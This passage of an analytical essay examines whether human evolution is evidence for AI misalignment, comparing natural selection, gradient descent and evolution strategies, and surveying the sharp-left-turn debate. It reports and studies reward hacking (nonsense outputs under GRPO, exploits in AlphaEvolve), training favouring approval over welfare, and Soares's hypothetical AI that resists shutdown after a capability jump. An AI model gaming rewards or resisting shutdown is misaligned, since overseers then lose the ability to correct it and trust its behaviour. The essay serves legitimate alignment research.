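Sotala also doubts the usual story that evolution relied on the desire for sex to produce children until contraception separated the two. Sex alone was never enough, since a baby dies unless someone wants to keep it alive. People also limited their families long before modern contraception. According to an anthropology book Sotala quotes, the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. During fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally want fewer children than farmers do, because foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp, while farmers can put children to work. So Sotala thinks evolution gave people several desires and a complicated way of weighing them, which still works as it always did. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22 percent of respondents neither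 had children nor wanted any, while the other 78 percent had or wanted them.

These facts refute the idea that our ancestors simply had as many babies as they could, but they don't show that today's small families serve fitness. Limiting births can raise the number of descendants in one setting and lower it in another. A forager who can carry only one child may raise more survivors by spacing births widely. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) cites some disputed evidence that family sizes in traditional societies are close to the size that maximises fitness locally. Parents in rich countries can keep almost every child alive, yet they have fewer children than their great-grandparents did.

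Evolutionary researchers have proposed two kinds of explanation for small families. The adaptive explanation is that parents with few children invest more in each, so the children become richer and, over several generations, the family ends up with more descendants than it would otherwise have had. The maladaptive explanation is that people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these used to lead to more surviving children, and they keep striving even though this is no longer true. The maladaptive explanation has the same form as the sugar example, with status in place of sweetness.

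Goodman and colleagues tested the two explanations on 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, using national registers to trace their descendants through 2009. They estimated each person's long-term fitness by taking every living descendant's expected number of further children, multiplying it by that descendant's relatedness to the original person (1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and so on), and adding up the results.

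Small families did help children get ahead. People who grew up with at most one sibling had better school marks than people from families of seven or more children, by about a third of a standard deviation. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes, and some of these advantages were still visible among their grandchildren. But these advantages did not lead to more descendants. The more children members of the cohort had, the more grandchildren and great-grandchildren they had, in an almost straight line that did not flatten even among the largest families. The average member of the cohort had 1.7 children, far below the number that would have maximised descendants.

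This is good evidence for the maladaptive explanation and about as direct a test of premise 4 as anyone has made. However, the cohort comes from one part of one country, and because family sizes weren't randomly assigned, people who chose large families may have differed from the rest in other ways that gave them more grandchildren. The estimate also leaves out help to relatives, so it measures something narrower than inclusive fitness. This omission probably matters little. By Hamilton's rule, forgoing a child raises a person's inclusive fitness only if it enables their brothers and sisters to have more than two extra children between them, which is hard to reconcile with small families throughout the population.

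Births have declined outside Sweden too. Goodman and colleagues wrote in 2012 that more than half of the world's population had fertility below the replacement rate, roughly 2.1 children per woman. Fertility for the world as a whole is above that rate. A commenter on Cannell's essay, described below, put it at 2.3, which would still mean slow growth, and added that natural selection will replace groups below replacement with groups that have more children. Another replied that the differences between these groups are mostly cultural and that birth rates have fallen wherever countries have grown richer, so culture may keep changing faster than genes can respond.

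Selection still acts on humans. Goodman and colleagues report that earlier research has consistently found selection for an earlier first birth in both sexes, in modern as well as traditional societies. Selection would not favour earlier births if people already had children at the ages that maximised fitness. A study of American women also found selection for shorter height, lower cholesterol and lower blood pressure. Such studies usually use a person's number of children as a proxy for fitness, and in the Swedish data this number had a correlation of 0.84 with estimated long-term fitness. None of this research establishes how fast the genes are changing.

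### Success by which count

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell measures evolutionary success by the number of copies of human genes, not by the size of individual families. He puts humans more than four orders of magnitude above a typical great ape species, which implies fewer than 800,000 animals in that species, given about eight billion people. He dismisses Soares's complaint that people don't reason about their fitness as a quibble about design, because he thinks only the number of copies matters. A brain running on about 20 watts could not calculate its fitness anyway, so he considers a set of proxies the best available solution.

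Cannell counts misalignment as a failure only if it drives the score on evolution's objective towards zero. He argues that if intelligence commonly made species lose interest in reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of civilisations built by earlier species that died out, perhaps intelligent dinosaurs. The absence of ruins is weak evidence, since it is just as likely if no other species ever became intelligent enough to build a civilisation. That leaves humans as the only case, and the outcome for them is not yet known.

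The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre replied that selection increases the frequency of some genes relative to their rivals, not the total number of genes. Suppose gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more but makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less for each copy of A in the population. Gene B does the reverse. A will spread to everyone even if the species then dies out, and B will disappear. The tall plants spread in the same way while average fitness fell. TekhneMakre accepts that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers while a species has room to grow, but expects this phase to be short.

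Cannell answered that selection also acts between larger groups, which protects species against genes like A. Biological theory supports this only to a limited extent. Gardner shows that natural selection raises the average fitness of groups by the genetic variance between them only if there is no selection within the groups. The Portuguese man-of-war meets this condition because it is a colony of genetically almost identical animals, but human groups do not, because their members compete with one another. Cannell is right that species sometimes replace other species, but that process contributed little to the evolution of the human brain.

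A large population is also weak evidence of what its members want. A commenter who defended Cannell suggested measuring success by total body mass. Only cattle outdo humans on this measure, because people breed them for food, and nobody would infer that cattle are trying to multiply. TekhneMakre argues that people developed technology for their own reasons, and that the power it gave them over the world has for a time meant more people. TekhneMakre would judge what people want by what they do when they are free to choose.

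Many people choose not to have children they could have. They use contraception even when they could afford to raise a child, and few men show much interest in donating sperm. TekhneMakre adds that the thought of a world populated by copies of oneself is repellent. Cannell points to men who do go to great lengths to donate sperm, some of whom commit serious crimes to do so, and to Elon Musk's many children. TekhneMakre accepts the donors as counterexamples but not Musk, who could presumably have had far more children by donating. Contraception is stronger evidence than the shortage of sperm donors, because sperm banks turn most applicants away.

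Cannell dismisses all this, arguing that individuals fail to reproduce in every species and that selection depends on such failures. Selection works the same way whether an animal died young or chose not to breed, but the difference matters for inner misalignment, which is a claim about what the animal is trying to do.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether people count one person's children, one person's descendants over several generations (a lineage), or the whole species, and whether they compare that count with what others achieved or with what was attainable.

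| Unit | Compared with what others achieved | Compared with what was attainable |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Varies widely, as in any species | Most people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could raise |
| Lineage | Larger families leave more descendants, in the Swedish data | The average Swede in the cohort fell far short |
| Species | Enormous success next to other great apes | Unknown |

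The last entry is unknown because nobody can say how many people there would be if humans cared more about having children. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that there might be fewer, since the drives that compete with reproduction also led people to build industrial civilisation. One reader objected that nobody could define or measure such a comparison. The reader argued that anyone can see, however, that people now have children at a rate "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum".

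Cannell's success story and TekhneMakre's failure story are therefore both true, but they bear on different claims about AI. The individual and lineage rows support the claim that selection on a measure can build something that pursues other ends. The species row counts against the claim that pursuing other ends must soon lead to a very low score on that measure. Cannell's comparison also depends on a large population, in which individual oddities average out. He admits that it would fail if a single AI system took over the world, which he likens to one medieval person conquering the world by magic. He puts the probability that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on inclusive fitness at 50 to 90 percent, and regards the remaining risk as clearly high.

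By the end of their exchange, published as *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre had changed position without adopting Cannell's, and now doubted that evolution has a utility function, meaning a ranking of possible futures that guides how something acts. On this view, evolution doesn't plan, and no long-run future is better or worse for it. A program that searches for fast chip layouts optimises in the same limited way, since it reliably finds them but has no preferences about the rest of the world. Cannell replied that evolution still pushes populations in a definite direction, towards fitness in the current environment, and that this direction is its utility function.

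Both sides agree about what selection does but disagree about what to call it. TekhneMakre proposed the term *selection-misalignment* for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another, and reserved *values-misalignment* for cases where one agent builds a second that acts against the first one's goals. Humans are an example only of selection-misalignment, since evolution has no goals for them to act against.

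## How natural selection differs from gradient descent

Premise 5 of the evolution argument is that training an AI system resembles natural selection in the relevant ways. The two appear to have little in common, since selection works through the births and deaths of random variants, while gradient descent calculates an adjustment to each parameter of a network and applies it. Much of this difference is in efficiency. A more important difference for the AI argument is that selection works on genes, while gradient descent works on the network that acts.

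### Selection as a rough gradient

Gradient descent changes the parameters θ by −ε ∂J/∂θ. A computer gets the derivative from backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the error to find how much each parameter contributed. Nothing in nature does this for genes. But Price's selection term, the covariance of relative fitness with a character, contains a gradient. If relative fitness rises by b for every unit of the character, the covariance equals b, the slope of fitness, times the character's variance. In the invented population of four plants, relative fitness rises by 0.5 per metre of height and the variance of height is 1 square metre, so selection adds 0.5 metres, the same answer as before. Selection therefore moves a population towards higher fitness at a speed that depends on how much heritable variation there is, and it cannot change a character that does not vary,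 however useful a change would be.

Engineers use the same effect to train neural networks, in a family of methods called *evolution strategies*. The program makes N copies of a network, adds a small random change to every parameter of each copy, and measures each copy's reward. It then moves the original network towards the changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below:

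Δθ = (α/N) Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

Copy i has parameters θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve and σ sets the size of the change. Zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which the copy's reward exceeds the average, and α is the step size. Because the Zs average zero, the formula computes a covariance between standardized reward and random change. Apart from scale, this covariance is Price's selection term with network parameters in place of plant height.

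Suppose a network has two parameters, p and q, and a reward of 3p + q, so the true gradient is (3, 1). A program can find this gradient without calculus by testing four copies of the network, which try every combination of raising or lowering p and q by 1. Raising both changes the reward by +4, raising p and lowering q by +2, lowering p and raising q by −2, and lowering both by −4. Multiplying each copy's change in p by its change in reward and averaging gives (4 + 2 + 2 + 4)/4 = 3. The same calculation for q gives (4 − 2 − 2 + 4)/4 = 1. If the changes were random rather than balanced like this, the estimate would be right only on average.

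Natural selection keeps or loses whole organisms and does not take weighted averages of them. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a procedure closer to that. It mutates every parameter of a single network by a random amount with standard deviation σ, keeps the mutant if the loss does not rise, and otherwise goes back to the original. For very small mutations, they proved that the average change per step is

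−(σ/√(2π)) ∇J/|∇J|

where ∇J is the list of all the derivatives of the loss. This is a step of fixed length in exactly the direction that gradient descent takes. Random mutations are equally likely to point any way, and the procedure discards the half that lead uphill. Among those it keeps, the sideways movements cancel out and the downhill ones remain. If the procedure also keeps some harmful mutants, with a probability that falls exponentially with the harm, the average step becomes proportional to ∇J, as in ordinary gradient descent.

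Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training small networks to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs on a 90-parameter network followed it closely. On a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs gave nearly the same value for every parameter as gradient descent.

This result helps defenders of the evolution analogy. If blind mutation and gradient descent lead to the same network, they also lead to the same goals, so the blindness of mutation cannot by itself explain why humans want things other than descendants. But the proof covers only a single network with a fixed design and tiny mutations. Whitelam and colleagues point out that methods that use interacting populations or change a network's layout do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Natural selection acts on interacting populations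 whose genomes recombine, and some mutations have large effects. It also ran only once on Earth, so the human outcome reflects one random path rather than the average of a thousand.

### The price of working blind

The agreement holds on average, but a single estimate made from a limited number of trials can be very poor. Each random change has a part that points along the gradient and a part that points sideways. In a network with d parameters, there is one useful direction and d − 1 useless ones, so the sideways part is about √(d − 1) times as long. Averaging over N trials helps because the useful parts add up while the sideways parts partly cancel. On a straight slope, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate that the combined step moves a distance α along the gradient and α√((d − 1)/N) sideways. The cosine of the angle between the step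 and the true gradient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a right angle, is therefore about

√(N/(N + d))

With 1,000 trials and a billion parameters, this is √(1,000/1,000,001,000), or about 0.001.

| Trials per step | Parameters | Cosine with the true gradient | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 million | 0.06 | 86.7° |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 0.001 | 89.94° |
| 30 | 7 billion | 0.00007 | 89.996° |
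| 333 million | 1 billion | 0.5 | 60° |

Backpropagation computes the exact gradient for a batch of training examples with only as much compute as a few runs of the network. An evolution strategy would need hundreds of millions of runs to get within 60 degrees of that gradient. *Hyper-ES* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2026) proves that as the number of parameters grows, even the best-aligned of a limited set of random changes approaches a right angle to the useful direction. The paper calls direct use of evolution strategies on models of this size highly ineffective, and proposes using gradients to find a few promising directions and evolution only to combine them.

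Yet Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, successfully used evolution strategies directly to fine-tune language models (train them further on a task) with up to 8 billion parameters. They used 30 trials per step, while earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. One task, Countdown, asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved rose from 31.2 to 66.8 percent, compared with 55.1 percent for the best reinforcement-learning method they tried.

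It is unclear which of the two approaches works better. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question and uses gradients to make the above-average ones more likely. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by a few percentage points. On Countdown with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues reached 56.4 percent with GRPO, while Qiu and colleagues reached at most 14.8 percent, so much of the disagreement comes from how well each group got GRPO to run. It seems well established that evolution strategies can train large models at all. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reduced the computation they need with a method called EGGROLL, which uses random changes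 of a simpler form, and Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, tested a faster version in fourteen settings on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Dailey and colleagues explain how a step that is almost entirely sideways can improve a model. With 30 trials on 7 billion parameters, the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit in the useful one. Sideways movement lowers the reward only where the reward surface curves downwards, and the expected loss from it is

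(α²/2N) tr Q

where tr Q adds up the curvature over all directions. Once N is large enough to make this small, more trials add almost nothing. In their tests on a Sudoku task, the gain per step levelled off at about 30 trials. Large language models evidently tolerate enormous random changes to their parameters.

They also found that training can keep improving a model even when all 30 altered copies do worse than the original. Some copies do less badly than others, and the weighted average uses these differences to find a direction that improves the model. Natural selection has no equivalent step, so if every offspring is less fit than its parent, the next generation is less fit too. The success of evolution strategies with 30 trials therefore does not show that natural selection is equally efficient.

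### What happens where the score is indifferent

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn, using either evolution strategies or GRPO. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far. Most of this movement was a random walk, in which the expected squared distance after T steps is α²dT/N. With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, N = 30 and T = 100, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and the measured distance after the first task was 87.28.

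The walk affected behaviour that the training did not score. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent under evolution strategies but rose slightly, to 78.3 percent, under GRPO. Changes on untrained tasks averaged 53 percent of the change on the trained task under evolution strategies and 23 percent under GRPO, though the three runs differed widely. However, the model became better at following instructions under evolution strategies and slightly worse under GRPO. Abdi and colleagues saw a similar loss in a smaller model. Its Countdown score levelled off after about 200 steps, but its accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning kept falling, eventually by about 10 percent.

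In evolution, genes with little effect on reproduction can become common or rare by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. Gradient descent, by contrast, hardly moves a parameter that has no effect on the loss. This suggests that evolved minds contain more accidental features than networks trained by gradient descent, which is a reason to doubt premise 5. The reason is modest because a language model's pretraining starts from random parameters, and gradient descent leaves them unchanged where they don't affect the loss.

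The two methods may also differ in reward hacking. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer concisely, rewarding it only for how closely an answer's length matched that of the shortest correct answer. When trained using GRPO with little or no penalty for departing from the original model, the model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. A larger penalty prevented this. The researchers saw no such hacking with evolution strategies, which earned similar rewards without any penalty.

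Qiu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the method rewards a whole neighbourhood of similar networks. In the notation of *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), evolution strategies maximise the expected value of R(θ + σε), the average reward of randomly altered copies of a network. A trick that works only for one precise setting of the parameters would fail in most of the copies and so receive little reward. This is plausible, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism still lacks direct evidence, and their comparison rests on one model, one task and four runs per setting. The method also offers no protection against a trick that survives small changes to the parameters, because averaging over the copies would not reduce its reward.

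Robust tricks can be common in evolutionary search over computer programs. In AlphaEvolve, a language model generates changes to code and a scoring program selects which versions to keep. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that reward hacking is a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. One user described a run that created a new kind of list and changed the meaning of its length. The search is still evolutionary, although its mutations come from a model that can write inventive code rather than from random changes to parameters. The conciseness result therefore seems to depend on what the search alters and how, and gives little reason to think that selection in general resists hacking.

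### A genome that builds a learner

Natural selection changes the brain only indirectly, through the genome, which the comparison so far has ignored. The genome guides the growth of a brain, which then learns for a lifetime before the process repeats. This is *two-level optimisation*, a slow outer search over learners that do their own faster learning. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, assumes conservatively that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, for each step of selection. None of what the brain learns from those updates passes into the genes.

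The human genome is too small to record all the connections in an adult brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four letters and so carries at most two bits. That makes roughly 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, for the whole body. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Recording a single bit for each connection would take more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity, and recording which neuron each connection leads to would take about 36 bits per connection, or roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

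A genome can partly get around this limit by encoding rules that the growing body applies repeatedly, but short rules cannot produce every possible wiring diagram. Most of what an adult knows must be learned, and genes influence that learning indirectly, through sensors, rough wiring and reward signals. A sweetness receptor is easy to build and much the same in everyone. But the idea of having descendants in a hundred years forms through experience, if at all, in circuits that differ between brains, so there is no obvious fixed place where genes could attach a reward to it.

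This limit could explain why selection produced a taste for sugar and not a wish for descendants. It may not be strict, because people also seem to have innate motives about abstract things, such as status, and nobody can fully explain how genes produce them. The explanation does not apply to AI, because gradient descent edits the same system that later acts. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes, and gradient descent can adjust every parameter. If the model has formed an internal representation of a concept, the next training step can strengthen or weaken that representation's influence on what the model writes.

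### Ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs

Pope also infers from the two levels that ancestral and modern humans are different systems, which grew from nearly the same genes but learned from different data. Each brain starts fresh and learns throughout its life from rewards and from errors in its predictions. The usual account says that evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and then deployed them in the modern one, where they misbehaved, but no ancestral human was ever moved into a modern city. Pope compares ancestral and modern humans to two training runs, and concludes that differences between their behaviour provide no evidence about how a single trained AI system will behave once its circumstances change.

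Contraception is a good test of this objection. If a woman grew up as a forager, moved to a city at thirty and began to take the pill, she would be acting under one set of conditions on desires she had learned under another, as in the train-and-deploy story. But a woman born in the city grew up knowing about contraception, and she formed her plans for work, love and children in a world that had it. Pope's account is right about her learned plans.

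However, some real people have resembled the imagined forager. When the pill came on sale in the United States in 1960, its first users had grown up without it, and millions of women took it up within a few years. Their desires carried over to an option that had not existed when those desires formed. The comparison is imperfect, because older methods of contraception existed and the women went on learning as adults. But it shows that real people can experience, within their lifetimes, the kind of shift that Pope says the evolutionary comparison lacks.

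The innate part of the example also fits his description less well. A brain may be new, but selection shaped the genes that make sex pleasurable and sugar sweet under ancestral conditions, and those genes now operate almost unchanged in modern bodies. The train-and-deploy picture therefore applies to the drives that steer people's learning, while the two-run picture applies to what they learn.

People who use contraception still get all the pleasure that the brain treats as a reward, so their behaviour fits the brain's learning signal. The mismatch is between that signal and reproductive success. The corresponding mistake in AI would be to take a reward that gave good results in old training runs and reuse it in a new run with different tasks, where scoring well on it no longer produces what the developers want. This is a real danger, but it concerns the choice of reward for a new model,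 which is a different problem from a finished model going wrong after release.

Pope's objection therefore makes contraception a weaker precedent for that second failure, but does not make the failure less likely. AI systems may be more exposed to it than people are because, as Abdi and colleagues note, most leading language models stay fixed after training. People keep adjusting to new surroundings, whereas a fixed model can adapt only through what it works out from its input text.

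### Having the concept and having the motive

Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so natural selection could not have produced someone who aimed at it. A language model, by contrast, can learn about human welfare from its training text, in which many people explain what hurt them, what they are grateful for and what they consider unfair. Telling these apart helps the model predict the text, and a model that reliably identifies which of two actions would injure someone must represent the difference in some form. By the time developers begin to train it as an assistant, the model therefore already represents something close to their goal.

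The usual reply is that understanding a concept does not mean being motivated by it. Evolutionary biologists understand inclusive fitness, yet they use contraception like everyone else. A skilled fraudster has to understand honesty. Language models need concepts of welfare to predict what both torturers and nurses say.

This reply is correct, but the biologists are weaker evidence than they appear. They learned the concept of fitness after their basic drives were in place, and selection has had only two or three generations to act on people who understand it. Language models learn the relevant concept first, during text prediction, and the later training that shapes the assistant can build on it. Nobody has seen what selection would do over a long period to minds that understood fitness from the start. The human record therefore shows that a mind can know about a goal without adopting it,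 but not that an outer search tends to leave such a concept unused when using it would help the system score well.

The text that teaches a model about human welfare also teaches it about raters, tests, grading rules and flattery. If human raters reward pleasing answers over helpful ones, a model guided by its concept of approval will score higher than one guided by its concept of welfare, and training will strengthen the reliance on approval. A model that has the right concept can learn the intended goal, but whether it does depends on which concept best predicts the reward and, when several predict it equally well, on which one the learning method selects.

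### Whether the differences leave the lesson intact

*The Standard Analogy* is a fictional dialogue about AI risk between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia. Doomimir grants that gradient descent differs from natural selection but considers the differences irrelevant to his conclusion. Like Yudkowsky, he cites humans as the only known case of an outer search producing general intelligence, and he thinks they refute the idea that training on a reward will produce a system that pursues the reward.

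Part of the defence is solid and does not depend on biology. Two networks with different goals that act alike throughout training, like the agents in the maze with red doors, have the same loss. The loss also has a derivative of exactly zero along any parameter change that alters only what a network would do outside training. In these cases, even an exact gradient for every parameter gives gradient descent no more information than selection has. Both processes determine behaviour where they measure it, and they constrain goals only to the extent that the goals affect that behaviour.

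Neither natural selection nor gradient descent can distinguish between goals that produce identical behaviour. Which of those goals results depends on the process's inductive bias, and the two processes differ in this respect. Natural selection acted on the human genome, so it had to work through sensors and crude rewards, without access to the target concept. Gradient descent on a language model starts from a network full of human concepts and edits that network directly. Anyone who wants to apply the human result to AI has to argue that the biases are alike. The limitation the two processes share doesn't show that they are.

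Simplicia accepts that a reward need not become the goal, but she argues that the key issue is how much the outer process measures. In her account, natural selection measures only which genes spread, so many odd collections of drives could have spread them. AI developers can score billions of examples, each of which rules out some possible networks. She cites a network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Inspection showed that it contained a genuine method for modular addition. Doomimir agrees that the shortest program fitting enough such sums would probably handle larger ones, but he attributes this to arithmetic and that kind of search, and denies that it holds for training in general.

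Simplicia's point is strongest for text prediction, where training scores the model on every word. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, where a long answer may receive a single score at the end. Like a count of descendants at the end of a life, that score gives little information about which steps were good. She answers that developers use reinforcement learning to lightly steer a model already shaped by text prediction, often with a penalty for moving far from the original model. This is less reassuring as developers rely more on outcome rewards to create new abilities. Unlike natural selection, training also takes place in conditions that developers can choose.

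Doomimir also makes an argument that does not depend on evolution. If a future that people survive requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, then only about one goal in 10³⁰ will do, and making a model behave more like a human might get only a few of those bits right. Simplicia doubts that the target is so narrow. She asks how much it would matter if someone reconstructed Shakespeare's lost plays approximately rather than word for word. Doomimir assumes the number of bits, and neither natural selection nor gradient descent provides a way to measure it.

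## Whether AI abilities will jump as human abilities did

Modern humans appeared about 300,000 years ago, began farming about 12,000 years ago and landed on the Moon in 1969. Only about 600 generations separate the start of farming from the Moon landing, so natural selection had little time to redesign the brain in between. According to the sharp left turn hypothesis, AI abilities will jump in a similar way, too quickly for developers to correct a system whose good behaviour has not kept up with its abilities.

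Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects some team to build a system that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats. He compares this to humans reaching the Moon without generations of selection against bad rocket engineers. He also notes that on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, the record for life on Earth rose sharply once humans built machines. An AI would not have to rewrite its own code first, he argues, because humans outstripped other animals without any such control over their brains.

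Soares also explains why good behaviour would lag behind abilities. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so different systems develop similar abilities, but nothing comparable steers their goals towards what their makers want. He imagines a team that decides alignment was easy after training an AI to accept being switched off and to answer moral questions correctly. After its abilities jump, the AI still reasons well, but it resists shutdown because it can achieve little once it is off.

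People dispute how much of the case for disaster depends on such a jump. Clara Collier complains in *More Was Possible* that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* spends two sentences of its introduction on fast progress to superhuman AI and hardly defends the idea, yet insists that humanity gets only one real attempt at alignment. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a fast jump. She seems right that near-certainty of disaster is hard to defend without a fast jump, though gradual progress could also end badly if developers misread the warnings from weaker systems.

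### How culture could have caused the human jump

Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to culture rather than to any sudden improvement in the brain. Lifetime learning does not pass into the genes, so nearly all of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. While human learning was also lost this way, gradual improvements in the brain brought modest results. Culture then let each generation build on what the last had learned. For example, a child whose mother shows her how to make a fish hook can spend her own life improving it.

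His arithmetic starts from the brain's two learning updates per second, which come to about 1.26 billion for each step of selection. If one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, then culture advances by the equivalent of

1.26 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 126,000

updates per generation. Pope rounds this to 100,000 times the speed of biological evolution.

The calculation treats one brain update as worth one step of selection. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better, but one could argue the opposite, since a step of selection draws on the lives of a whole population and many brain updates concern things like where someone left a basket. The result is proportional to each assumption:

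| Updates per second | Share that survives in culture | Worth of one update, in steps of selection | Speed of culture relative to genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 126,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1.26 million |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 126 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1/1,000 | 126 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 1/1,000 | 0.13 |

Culture still comes out much faster if one assumption is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but two such errors in the same direction eliminate its advantage. The historical record is therefore the best evidence that culture is much faster, though the arithmetic does not predict that record in detail. A reader of Pope's essay counted two jumps in human abilities, one when people began to behave in recognisably modern ways and another when they took up farming. A fixed speed advantage would not explain the long gap between them. Part of the explanation may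 be that discoveries feed more people, who then make more discoveries.

### Whether AI training has a similar reserve

On Pope's account, brains did an enormous amount of learning that was lost until culture preserved some of it. He argues that AI developers have no comparable amount of lost learning to recover. They put most of their computation into a single large training run and keep the resulting network, rather than deleting the result of billions of learning steps and then making one small change to the design. He doubts that OpenAI used as much computation to tune GPT-4's design as it did in the final run. Researchers have also tried two-level methods, including one that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, but later work achieved about the same performance with almost all of that computation removed.

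Developers usually train each new model from scratch, so they discard the computation spent on earlier ones. But each leading model uses several times more computation than its predecessor. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only 11 percent as much as the newest, or 50 percent if the factor were three. Even perfect reuse of past training would therefore be a modest gain compared with the factor of a billion that Pope sees in human history.

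He says AI abilities would jump for the same reasons human abilities did only if a developer built a learner whose objective omits human values, gave it billions of times more optimisation than the process that designed it, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps, where other carmakers would learn nothing from the explosions.

He accepts that AI progress could accelerate suddenly if AI systems did AI research or gathered training data that gave them new abilities. Either would be a feedback loop, but he expects both to produce smaller jumps than human culture did, and he thinks developers can test them on current systems. He also distinguishes a fast rise in ability from a sharp left turn, which requires alignment to fail at the same time.

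### Doubts about the history

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave Pope's essay first prize in a contest, which prompted Jan Kulveit to reply in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*. Kulveit points out that animals have long passed on more than genes. Their young imitate them, hormones in the womb affect offspring, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do so, which could support a great deal of imitation. If teaching the next generation offered such a large and easy gain, it is odd that no other species did it.

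A commenter objected that none of these channels can transmit much general knowledge without language. That seems right. Monkeys have neurons that respond to observed actions, but this does not show that they teach each other much. Another participant replied that symbolic language is the kind of invention that can make progress discontinuous. Transmission remains important, but the exchange does not settle whether it grew gradually or depended on a discovery.

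Kulveit suggests that culture was a second evolutionary search, in which ideas compete and spread among brains much faster than genes do. This search led to fire, symbols and trade. Once there was more worth learning, selection would have favoured better learners, so human children's great capacity to absorb knowledge may be a result of the jump in human abilities rather than its cause. Similarly, he notes that chihuahuas are very different from wolves, but nobody would infer that their ancestors had a hidden surplus of loyalty.

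In a toy version of the story, an ancestor who repeats exactly the right 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. People might have been able to teach one another such a string long before anyone found it. If one person in 10,000 then had it and every carrier passed it to all offspring, half the population would have it after about 23 generations, since the ratio of carriers to others grows by half each generation. Progress would look smooth until the discovery and then change abruptly, even though nobody had become better at learning or teaching.

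Nobody knows whether some change to AI development, such as an untried training method, would unlock a large reserve of ability. Kulveit pointed out one inefficiency in GPT-4, which forgot what a user had taught it when the user opened a new chat. This resembles the loss of an animal's learning at death more closely than anything in Pope's account of training. Developers can train a later model on records of conversations, but it is unclear how much ability they would gain by preserving everything. The example weakens Pope's claim that no large reserve exists, but it doesn't show that one does.

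### How much a known cause leaves to infer

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that even if Pope has the history right, he draws too strong a conclusion from it. In the exchange under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz argues that useful comparisons are mostly between cases whose causes differ in some respects. He says that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and humans consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would find that reassuring about AI, so the actual history should be at least somewhat worrying.

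Pope answered in terms of probability. Let G be the hypothesis that learning systems in general tend to jump. The human jump then changes the odds of G as follows:

odds of G afterwards = odds of G before × P(jump if G) ÷ P(jump if not G)

Pope reads Soares as putting the last probability near 0, but he puts it near 1 himself, because culture would have caused a human jump whether or not G is true. He considers Mowshowitz's gradual civilisation close to impossible and says it would contradict nearly all of his models.

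Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose someone starts with even odds on G and is sure that G would produce a human jump. If a jump without G had only a 5 percent chance, seeing one raises the probability of G to 95 percent. If a jump was certain even without G, the probability stays at 50 percent. Someone who finds Kulveit persuasive might give Pope's explanation a 60 percent chance of being right and, if it is wrong, put the chance of a jump without G at 20 percent. The total chance of a jump without G is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the probability of G rises to about 60 percent.

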